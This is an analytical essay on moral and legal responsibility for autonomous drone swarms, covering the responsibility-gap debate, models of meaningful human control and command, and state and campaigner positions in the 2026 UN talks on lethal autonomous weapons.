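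It would help the families more if states accepted Switzerland's view that a malfunction doesn't excuse a state. An army that knows its swarms' error rate can estimate how many wrong attacks they will make in a year, so it is hard to call those attacks unforeseeable. That weakens the objection a government could make that it owes nothing for a drone's malfunction, just as it owes nothing when a shell lands short through nobody's fault.

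## Is setting goals and limits enough for moral responsibility?

Setting a swarm's goals and limits can make a commander morally responsible for the people it kills, but only if she understands what the swarm might do within those limits and could justify any strike they allow. Moral responsibility is broader than criminal guilt, because someone can deserve blame for a careless launch that isn't a war crime.

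### The responsibility gap

People usually hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can fairly blame either of them for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict its behaviour. Matthias thought society would have to face this gap in responsibility, since giving up such machines wasn't realistic.

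Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war and reached a stricter conclusion. He considered blaming the designers, the officer who ordered the attack and the machine itself, but found none of these options satisfactory. Because a just war requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He objected to simply declaring the officer responsible, because officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

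One reply is that the officer controlled whether to take the risk. A driver who speeds through fog doesn't choose whom she hits, but she is still to blame. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) attributes this view of commanders to the philosopher Susanne Burri. In her view, a conscientious commander uses an autonomous weapon only where it can identify when killing is permissible, and one who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the results.

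This reply works in many cases. If a commander sends her swarm over a town despite a warning about buses, and the swarm destroys one, she is responsible for the deaths even though she never chose that bus. If she sends it over a desert she has carefully searched, and it destroys a lost bus that has driven in, the deaths are a terrible accident, and since nobody acted wrongly, nobody is escaping blame.

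The difficult cases lie in between. Suppose the commander trusted a reviewer who said the software could recognise buses. The reviewer trusted the company's tests, which the company had run in a country where buses look different. Each made a small and perhaps excusable mistake, and together the mistakes led to the deaths of twenty passengers.

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people make a series of decisions before any such weapon goes into action. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's claim of a gap too, on the grounds that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption.

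People made all the important decisions about the bus, but that shows only that they were involved. It may be that none of them did anything bad enough to deserve blame for twenty deaths. Even then, the commander, the reviewer and the company owe the families an explanation and have a duty to prevent it from happening again. Some kinds of responsibility can therefore remain when nobody deserves blame.

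### Does a swarm make the gap wider?

Complex technology generally makes it harder to say who is responsible because people and machines share tasks and affect one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains. A swarm involves more machines, and probably more companies.

A more radical argument in the philosophy of technology is that a swarm acts as a whole. On this view, no single drone controls what happens, and the people involved are also parts of the network. If so, responsibility can't depend on one person's full control over an action, and philosophers need a new theory that spreads responsibility across the network, including the machines.

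This is a good argument against blaming an individual drone. In the earlier example, enemy fire brought down drone A, and drone B switched to the vehicle beside the farmhouse. It would make no sense to ask which of them was at fault. But giving the drones a share of the responsibility would achieve nothing, since they can't explain themselves or make amends, and it would give people an excuse to accept less responsibility themselves. The argument is also weaker for a swarm with central control, where a person can inspect or overrule a single planner.

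When too many people push into a stadium, some may be crushed to death even though no one meant any harm or pushed especially hard. People still blame the organisers who sold too many tickets, because overcrowding is known to cause crushes. Likewise, a commander doesn't need to predict the exact interaction that sends a drone to the farmhouse to be responsible for it, if she knows that losing drones can change the swarm's targets.

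A swarm does make it harder to say what she controls. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if two things are true of some order she could give:

- If she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If she didn't give it, the outcome wouldn't occur.

The hypothetical operator may well pass for the outcome "the swarm attacks armour in the box", but she fails for "the swarm attacks the vehicle beside the farmhouse", because the same order leads to different results depending on whether A survives. A single autonomous weapon can raise this problem too, but in a swarm the fate of one drone can change what the others do.

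Himmelreich accepts that a commander may control only the probabilities of different outcomes. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that even this requires her to be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. Her confidence should fall as more soldiers, drones and other machines interact there. If she has good reason to doubt her picture, she can't use its inaccuracy as an excuse after she launches the swarm.

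### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, such as the presence of civilians. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their moral responsibility for it.

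Neither condition requires a person to approve each target. The system can also include the people and procedures around the drones, so a commander who keeps a swarm away from a hospital is part of how the system responds to reasons.

The hypothetical operator's swarm could come close to meeting both conditions in an empty desert. She has dealt with the danger to civilians by choosing the place, and we can suppose she understands the drones. Surrender is still a problem, because if a crew climbs out with raised hands and neither the software nor a person reacts, the system has failed to respond to one of the strongest reasons not to attack.

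In a town, the swarm might meet the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. Suppose the commander has trained with it for months and knows that it attacks anything with a turret, tracks and a hot engine, whoever is standing nearby. If she launches it anyway and bystanders die, their deaths can be traced to her, so there is no responsibility gap. But the swarm doesn't respond to the presence of bystanders, so she lacks meaningful control even though she is to blame.

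A swarm can also pass tracking but fail tracing. Suppose the drones reliably avoid people on foot, prioritize vehicles in the open and stop attacking when a crew surrenders. Their commander arrived last week and concluded from a twenty-minute briefing that the software ensures compliance with the law, while the engineers think that is her job. This swarm may pass tracking for months, but it fails tracing from the start because nobody understands both the swarm and their own responsibility for it.

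| Swarm | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Empty desert, well-trained commander | Mostly passes, except for surrender | Passes |
| Town, attacks anything that matches, well-trained commander | Fails | Passes |
| Town, avoids civilians, badly briefed commander | Passes | Fails |
| Town, attacks anything that matches, badly briefed commander | Fails | Fails |

A swarm can fail tracking even when each drone does fairly well. Suppose each drone has an 80% chance of noticing people beside a tank, and breaks off its attack if it does. A single drone would attack 20% of the time. But in a swarm, the allocation software may send another drone after one breaks off. If up to four drones try in turn and their chances are independent, the probability that one of them attacks is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If all twelve can try, it is about 93%.

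The designer could solve this by making one drone's refusal binding on the rest, which would bring the figure back down to 20%. But an engineer who tested the drones one at a time wouldn't find the problem, and a commander who had seen only those test results would badly misjudge the risk she was accepting.

### Three jobs for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini define meaningful control by what it has to achieve. They think a person must do three jobs:

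- She is a fail-safe, who keeps a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm.
- She secures accountability, so that if the weapon breaks the law, somebody can be held criminally responsible.
- She keeps moral decisions with people, so that no machine decides about anyone's life, body or property, including those of enemy soldiers.

They want all three jobs done in every case, but they don't think every weapon needs the same kind of control. An earlier report of theirs, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapts a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

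1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets based on goals set in advance, without further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. They would accept level 3 for targets people have already chosen in planning, and for places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas. In their 2021 article, they would consider level 4 only for defences against objects such as incoming missiles. They reject level 5.

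The hypothetical mission is at level 5, or at level 4 if the operator watches and can abort. Both levels give the operator too little control for an attack on vehicles with people inside. Even in the desert, Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to approve each attack, because somebody has to check whether the crew is surrendering or wounded. They also treat swarming as a reason for more control, since it can make a weapon less predictable.

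Defenders of swarm-level control might say that the box and the forty-minute limit make up for this. Amoroso and Tamburrini call such an arrangement "boxed autonomy" and think it isn't enough unless the limits are so tight that every targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use two missile attacks to distinguish a person's choice of target from a weapon's. In the first, a person fires several missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that they don't all hit the same tank. This counts as level 1, because the person chose those tanks. In the second, a Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" for a target. Brimstone can't loiter, so its operator must already believe the box contains a target, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still think the missile makes the decision. They add that Britain's air force had Brimstone modified so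 that people could select targets by laser, because the original version didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

So on this view, coordination among the drones doesn't disqualify a swarm. The operator's swarm fails because she chose only a class of vehicle. If she had picked out a column of twelve tanks and left the drones to divide the tanks among themselves, she would have chosen the targets.

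This cautious default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less human control, which seems right when lives are at stake. Amoroso and Tamburrini also have a strong objection to control that ends with planning. A state has a duty of care towards civilians throughout an attack, and it can't fulfil that duty if it has given up its ability to influence events.

But more human involvement on their scale doesn't always mean better control. An operator rushing through twelve requests in a minute is at level 3, but she may do all three jobs worse than a well-prepared commander who launches at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly recognise this by also requiring good training and understandable software. It would make sense to require a minimum time for each decision too.

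### The case for command

Hepworth and colleagues would rather change the commander's role than have her supervise more closely. They argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, and that a weapon that depends on constant supervision gives the enemy a link to attack. Their "meaningful human command" extends mission command to machines. The commander remains accountable, and the unit's training, testing and procedures support her.

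They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves it afterwards.

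The vehicle probably did what a good human driver would have done, but the story is a poor model for an armed swarm because the vehicle relaxed its limits when it lost contact. If the drones added 7% to their forty minutes, they would keep attacking for almost three minutes after their permission had ended. A commander could approve the extra time afterwards, as she could harmlessly approve a detour, but that wouldn't help anyone the drones had already killed. If setting limits is supposed to make her responsible, the drones mustn't be able to loosen them.

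The story is also weak evidence that machines can take part in mission command. In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed whether machines could meet the principles of mission command and answered "Yes and No" for four of them, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "Yes", with qualifications for those two, and keep his "No" for mutual trust. They base the changes partly on the vehicle's success, which they wrote into the story themselves.

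Before the vehicle leaves, it repeats the mission and its main constraints back to the commander, as a soldier would. A swarm could usefully do something similar by taking recent aerial photographs of the box and marking everything in them that it would attack. If it marked an excavator, the commander would learn about the problem before launch.

Devitt (2023), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more detailed form of this preparation. She borrows from medicine, where patients can use an advance care directive to tell doctors which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" for periods when no person can intervene. It would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it is meant for, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also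 distinguish the functions that are the manufacturer's responsibility from the behaviour that the commander has authorised.

Most of the work would happen before the hypothetical operator signs. Lawyers, engineers and experienced soldiers would go through many simulated scenarios with her. They could slow down a fast attack until she could follow each decision, and they would have to break a swarm's behaviour into parts that a person can understand. During this process, she might decide that one drone's refusal should bind all the others, or that the swarm should never fly in snow.

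Devitt thinks a commander is morally responsible only if she makes her own decision, knows enough about the situation and can act on her intentions. A person who signs after a misleading or partial briefing doesn't meet these conditions. The directive could therefore help a great deal with tracing. It would help less with tracking, because the drones can follow a rule about surrendering soldiers only if they can recognise a surrender.

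Devitt acknowledges weaknesses in her model. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve outcomes, because a patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for. She also admits that a contract may not fully explain what a machine does if its behaviour is emergent, which is a serious problem for swarms.

The medical comparison is also flawed because a patient who refuses treatment accepts a risk to her own life, while a commander accepts risks for people in the box who never agreed to them. The commander's signature can show that she considered those people, but it can't give consent on their behalf. Some philosophers have suggested that a senior person could take responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous robots do, even without any causal link to the robots' actions. This would guarantee that someone answers for the deaths, but Sparrow's objection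 to blaming people for things they didn't control would apply again.

It also matters who signs the directive. Devitt suggests that the person who prepares it may need more patience for detail than a battlefield commander, and that armies might give the two jobs to different people. The preparer would then know the swarm well, while the commander would know the town. Unless the commander also understands the directive, neither knows enough to judge the attack.

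### Thirty soldiers and twelve drones

Suppose a captain sends a platoon of thirty soldiers, instead of twelve drones, to destroy the armoured vehicles in the box. She knows no more than the swarm's commander about which vehicles they will find, yet few people would say she has given up moral control over the attack. This makes the comparison with a human unit attractive.

But her soldiers can understand the purpose of an order, like the earlier captain who wouldn't blow up a bridge with refugees on it. A drone can account for a purpose such as "protect the village" only if somebody has turned that purpose into something its software can calculate.

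The soldiers can also refuse an order, and they have a duty to refuse if the captain tells them to shoot prisoners. An engineer can program a drone to hold fire near people on foot, and the drone may follow that rule more reliably than a frightened soldier would. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, suggested that robots without fear or anger might obey the law of war better than people, though he warned of "daunting problems" in achieving this. But the engineer's rule covers only the situations the engineer thought of, and a drone won't refuse an order simply because the order is wrong.

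An army can punish a soldier who shoots a prisoner. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an article in The Gradient, describes the worry that there may be nobody to punish after a robot kills someone. The army could scrap the drone or change its software, which might prevent another killing, but nobody would have been punished for the first one.

So thirty other people still make moral decisions after the captain gives her order. They can notice a mistake, refuse to take part and answer for what they do. That is part of why it is acceptable for her to give a general order. The commander of the swarm has no one below her, so her own decisions have to replace all the ones those thirty people would make.

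The comparison therefore supports command over a swarm only if the commander gives the drones much more detailed orders than she would give soldiers. Such detail goes against the spirit of mission command. Devitt's version of the comparison meets the need for detailed orders better than Hepworth and colleagues' version, because Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options and risks in advance than orders for people do.

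### Does a general order respect the person it kills?

Even a perfectly prepared order wouldn't answer Sparrow's (2016) objection, in *Robots and respect*, that using autonomous weapons fails to respect the enemy soldiers they kill. Building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that people must acknowledge one another as persons even in war, and that a decision to kill somebody must be compatible with this. When a machine launches the attack, nobody has decided whether that particular person should live or die.

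The hypothetical operator decided that the swarm could attack armoured vehicles. She never considered the three people in one of those vehicles and may never learn that they existed, and more precise limits wouldn't change that.

Burri replies that a machine can't be disrespectful. She argues that a robot following its algorithms is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think Burri reduces the decision whether to kill someone to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The lion also seems to be the wrong party to judge. If someone released lions into a village, the villagers would complain about whoever released them, and Sparrow can make the same complaint about people who release armed drones.

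A better reply comes from another article with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), which argues that autonomous weapons don't really differ on this point from weapons that armies already accept. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either, so if respect requires a decision about every individual, most artillery fails too. And if a swarm would kill fewer civilians than shelling, it would be hard to justify shelling to the victims' families as the more respectful choice.

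This reply, like the legal comparison with artillery, is stronger if the operator has already found a tank column than if she sends the swarm to search the box. It would be weaker still if the target profile described people instead of vehicles, because software would then pick them out by their shape and body heat.

The objection matters most in practice when someone tries to surrender. A soldier who climbs out of his tank with raised hands is appealing to someone on the other side to see him as a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn in their earlier report that autonomous weapons would systematically deny people that appeal. A soldier can't surrender to a shell either, but a shell can't detect him, and the gunner has usually fired it before the soldier raises his hands. A drone might have him on camera for twenty seconds while nobody is watching the video.

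## What rules do governments and campaigners propose?

Most rules that governments and campaigners propose would probably let the hypothetical operator launch her swarm over an empty desert. The proposals differ more on whether she could launch it over the town, and on whether a new treaty should forbid that launch or existing law should govern it. The Red Cross comes closest to banning the swarm everywhere, because it doubts that anyone can predict how a complex swarm will behave.

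### Two bans and a set of limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. It repeated this demand in November 2026, according to Anews. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use.

The ban on unpredictable weapons could decide the case regardless of the box. The ICRC considers swarms based on machine learning probably indiscriminate by nature. If the twelve drones rely on such software, the ICRC would presumably want them banned even in the desert. If they follow simple rules that engineers can test thoroughly, it would presumably want them restricted instead.

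The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people wouldn't protect the crew of a tank. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit weapons that react to a person's presence, or whose target profile "represents one or more persons". The operator's profile represents a tank, and the drone would attack that tank even if it were empty, so the ban wouldn't apply even though the three people inside may die. If she added armed men on foot to the profile, the ban would cover the same twelve drones.

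The ICRC says it's hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that armed groups would acquire such weapons, and that police would use them even though human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. These are good reasons to treat people and tanks differently, since police have little use for weapons that attack tanks. But the proposed ban would not protect a tank crew surrendering beside its tank.

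The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Under this rule, the operator could send her swarm after tanks but not civilian lorries the enemy has borrowed. The July 2026 draft of the UN text left the rule out, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots proposes similar rules. According to Anews, it would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's test is instead whether the weapon is predictable. A simple, well-tested swarm that has lost its radio link might pass that test but fail the campaign's, because nobody controls it.

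Stop Killer Robots' position on the desert case is hard to infer, because it depends on whether limits on area and time count as meaningful control. In March 2026 the campaign told delegates that chains of command "will and must always be human". Taken literally, that would rule out a swarm in which a leader drone picks targets for its squad.

### The clauses that decide the case

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) spent three years turning proposals like these into clauses, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its December 2025 draft differs from that report in several places, but sets out in detail how such rules would apply to a swarm.

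Its definition covers the operator's swarm, because a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Setting a target profile therefore doesn't exempt her from the rules.

According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in September that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for. An army therefore can't exempt a swarm by promising to leave its autonomous mode switched off. But this also makes it harder to apply the chair's distinction between a class of targets and a formation that the attackers have identified, because the same twelve drones could attack an identified column one day and search for any tank the next.

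Another loophole probably remains, because a drone that can't attack until somebody presses a button may fall outside the definition even if the operator has only five seconds to look. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the scope of the talks "very narrow", because it leaves out much of the military use of AI, particularly software that generates targets. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore encourage armies to add an approval button without giving the operator time to use it properly.

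The draft's most important rule prohibits any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. The operator can anticipate that the swarm will hit enemy tanks if she sends it over a carefully searched desert. If she sends it over the town, she can limit it to twelve strikes, but she can't anticipate whether one of them will destroy a bus. The rule would therefore seem to forbid launching the swarm over the town unless somebody keeps making judgements during the mission.

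The clause gives no threshold, however. With an error rate of 2% per engagement, a commander could say that she anticipated an average of 0.24 wrong attacks per mission, and a critic could reply that she had no idea whom those attacks would kill. The phrase "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law) doesn't settle the dispute, because it refers to existing law, whose meaning they already disagree about.

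The draft also lists measures that states "should" take, which is weaker than a prohibition. Several of them match the way the operator already controls her swarm:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | How the swarm would fare |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | She has set the first three, and the drones can strike only twelve times |
| Stop the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | Passes if the drones can't widen the box or extend the forty minutes |
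| Make timely deactivation possible "and/or" build in a way for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Passes with a working stop order, and perhaps with only a timer |
| Keep the weapon within a perimeter and restrict it to military objects | Passes if the drones know their position and recognise their targets |
| Have a person assess the legal obligations | Passes if one assessment at launch is enough |

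Two of these measures protect people less than they seem to. When the loss of drone A sent drone B to the vehicle beside the farmhouse, the box, the time limit and the target profile stayed the same, so the swarm arguably hadn't changed its mission parameters. A clause about changing parameters would prevent this only if it mentioned changes of target.

The "and/or" in the deactivation measure weakens it. A drone without a radio receiver could comply by shutting down after forty minutes. If families on tractors drove into the box in the twenty-fifth minute, nobody could stop the drone for the remaining fifteen minutes. States could fix this by requiring both a stop order and a timer, though if a jammer blocked the order, only the timer would be left.

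### What changed before September

The final report is weaker than many states wanted. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Besides the cuts to predictability and related requirements, the final version drops references to design and development, drops ethical considerations, and refers only to international humanitarian law instead of all international law.

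The loss of "design and development" from the text could matter most for a swarm, because engineers choose its allocation and composition rules. A text that covers only use constrains the engineers indirectly, through the commander who has to use what they designed. States can still examine the design in a weapons review.

According to the United Nations transcript, France's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the report left out several elements that needed more work, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The delegate also mentioned legal reviews of modified systems. If the operator's army replaced the drones' recognition software a week after a reviewer approved them, the new version might confuse buses with troop carriers, which the old one never did. A rule about when to repeat the review would therefore protect people in the town.

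States may also have changed the wording on control. In September, the chair, the United States and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgement". If that is the adopted phrase, "human" may describe only the judgement, and a government could argue that software on the drones supplies the control. But France said the text reaffirmed that humans exercise control, and Italy said that people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". These remarks come from automatic transcripts, so the exact words are uncertain.

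Italy's term "indirectly" allows the operator's swarm, because she controls each drone indirectly through the box, the time limit and the profile. But an official who approved the software five years earlier also has some indirect influence, so the term doesn't set a minimum level of control.

Türkiye went further just before the group adopted the report. Its delegate said for the record that the text shouldn't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that one paragraph allows autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". That phrase describes the operator's swarm well, although Türkiye's examples were self-protection and navigation, which raise fewer worries than choosing targets. Türkiye's interpretation doesn't bind other states.

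### The states that want a treaty

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed before the November conference that states start negotiating rules. In September, Austria's delegate had argued that humans must always remain in control and that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Swarms illustrate the second concern, because if one army counts a forty-minute mission as a single attack and another counts it as twelve, they can both claim to obey the same rule while taking very different levels of care.

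Supporters of a treaty don't all want the same kind. Switzerland is open to combining binding and political commitments. South Africa wants to negotiate but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because separate forums could divide states further. Panama regretted that the September report lacked the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control that an operator would need most.

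Estimates of support vary because they measure different commitments. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. By November, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026). In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. A government can support that call without accepting any particular limit on swarms.

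A treaty that started from the expert group's text would probably allow the operator's swarm in the desert and forbid an unsupervised launch over the town. Making such rules binding would make them harder for a government to abandon, but no more precise. A binding treaty that used the word "context-appropriate" could still leave the operator unsure what it allowed.

France supports rules. According to Gulf News, it bans lethal autonomous weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, deputy director of the French defence ministry's AI agency, says a commander ensures the human role through "appropriate control", whose scope depends on the system and the situation. The operator's swarm would be autonomous under the UN definition, but a French officer might call it partially autonomous because a commander had set its limits.

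### American judgement and Russian discretion

American delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. They argued that existing law doesn't require a fixed standard of human control and that such a standard could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities.

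The American wording suits swarm-level control better, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch even if she then loses her link to the drones. It's harder to claim that she still controls them. "Good faith" is also a less demanding test than it sounds. A commander who never read the manual might honestly but wrongly believe that her software recognises buses. Good faith alone wouldn't exclude her, so the word "care" would have to do so.

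Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase was in the 2012 version and stayed in the 2023 revision, and Gulf News gave it as the American position in November 2026. The directive doesn't specify a level, so the appropriate one could be approving each vehicle in the town and drawing a box in the desert.

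The 2023 directive sets more concrete limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, or else end them or get further input from the operator. This would require the twelve drones to stop attacking at the edge of the box and after forty minutes, but it is unclear whether they would also have to stop when they lose contact.

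The United States praised the September report and didn't reject further work on an instrument. It said the experts needed more time to clarify how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons, and it proposed that governments voluntarily share how they meet their obligations. If armies published the limits they place on swarms, outsiders could at least compare them. But voluntary sharing depends on the cooperation of the armies with the most to hide, and the American delegate proposed no way to check what they share.

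Russia's delegate said in September that there were no convincing arguments for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He argued that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide its form and methods. Russia could then count loading a V2U drone with images of tanks as control, even if nobody can contact it afterwards.

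The argument about reducing harm is serious, but it supports only reliable swarms. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate wouldn't prevent Russia from using a swarm that actually reduced harm.

### Israel, China and Britain

Israel opposed regulation at the November conference along with the United States and Russia, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that these three states, Belarus and North Korea cast the only five votes against the October resolution. The vote doesn't show whether Israel objects to particular limits on its weapons or to any binding rules at all, and the two objections would have different consequences for a swarm.

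Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's commitment to human control as rhetorical, with ample room for interpretation. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include being impossible to terminate once launched and expanding their own abilities through learning. A swarm that accepts a stop order would not fit that description, even over the town. It's less clear how China would classify the same swarm once an enemy has jammed it.

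In September 2026 China's delegate supported continuing to develop rules for emerging technologies and asked for a mandate that every state could accept. That condition preserves China's ability to block a rule it dislikes.

Britain wants to keep the work within the CCW and base it on international humanitarian law, with legal, military and technical experts involved. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters. This comes close to endorsing swarm-level control, but the policy does not specify which parameters would be enough in a town.

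### A limit from a supplier

Companies can also refuse to let armed forces use their products in certain weapons, as the AI company Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued in 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Gulf News.

This objection is about present reliability, so better software could resolve it. Anthropic's refusal also limits only what Anthropic supplies, so it would not affect the operator's drones if they ran a small recognition program from another company.

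### Two more years of talks

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which ended early on 21 November that year, instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so states settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. CNA reports that the agreed word was "elaborate".

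The choice of verb matters because a mandate to negotiate would have committed states to working on a binding treaty. The mandate they adopted still allowed the group to recommend one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Both descriptions are fair. The group now has the task of producing an instrument, but the CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block the result. A majority of 163 states in the General Assembly can't override its objection. States that lose patience could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but the states whose armies are most likely to use large swarms might not join it.

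The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. To settle the operator's case, an agreement would have to specify at least how long one human assessment remains valid, whether a swarm may change targets after losing a drone, and what the swarm must do when it loses contact. Until states reach one, existing law and each army's own policy govern her launch.

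In the table below, "inferred" marks a verdict that follows from a general position and was not stated about a swarm like hers.

| Position | Stated approach | Swarm over the desert | Swarm over the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people; limit the rest | Banned if it relies on machine learning, otherwise allowed within limits (inferred) | Banned if civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger strikes (stated for a similar case) |
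| Stop Killer Robots | Ban weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control; restrict the rest | Unclear | Probably banned (inferred) |
| December 2025 UN draft | Ban uses with effects that people can't anticipate and limit; recommend further measures | Allowed within limits (inferred) | Banned unless human judgement continues during the mission (inferred) |
| States seeking a binding treaty | Mostly negotiate from the expert group's text | Probably allowed within limits (inferred) | Probably banned without further human judgement (inferred) |
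| France | Ban fully autonomous weapons; allow partially autonomous ones | Depends on the category (inferred) | Depends on the category (inferred) |
| United States | Existing law and "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Allowed (inferred) | Left to existing law and policy (inferred) |
| Russia | Existing law; each state chooses its form of control | Allowed (inferred) | Left to existing law (inferred) |
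| Türkiye | Existing law; no "constant direct human control" | Allowed (inferred) | Left to existing law (inferred) |
| Israel | Opposes the proposed regulation | Left to existing law (inferred) | Left to existing law (inferred) |
| China | Ban "unacceptable" weapons; allow others | Allowed if people can stop it (inferred) | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Existing law and "context-appropriate human involvement" | Allowed (inferred) | Depends on the limits and supervision (inferred) |
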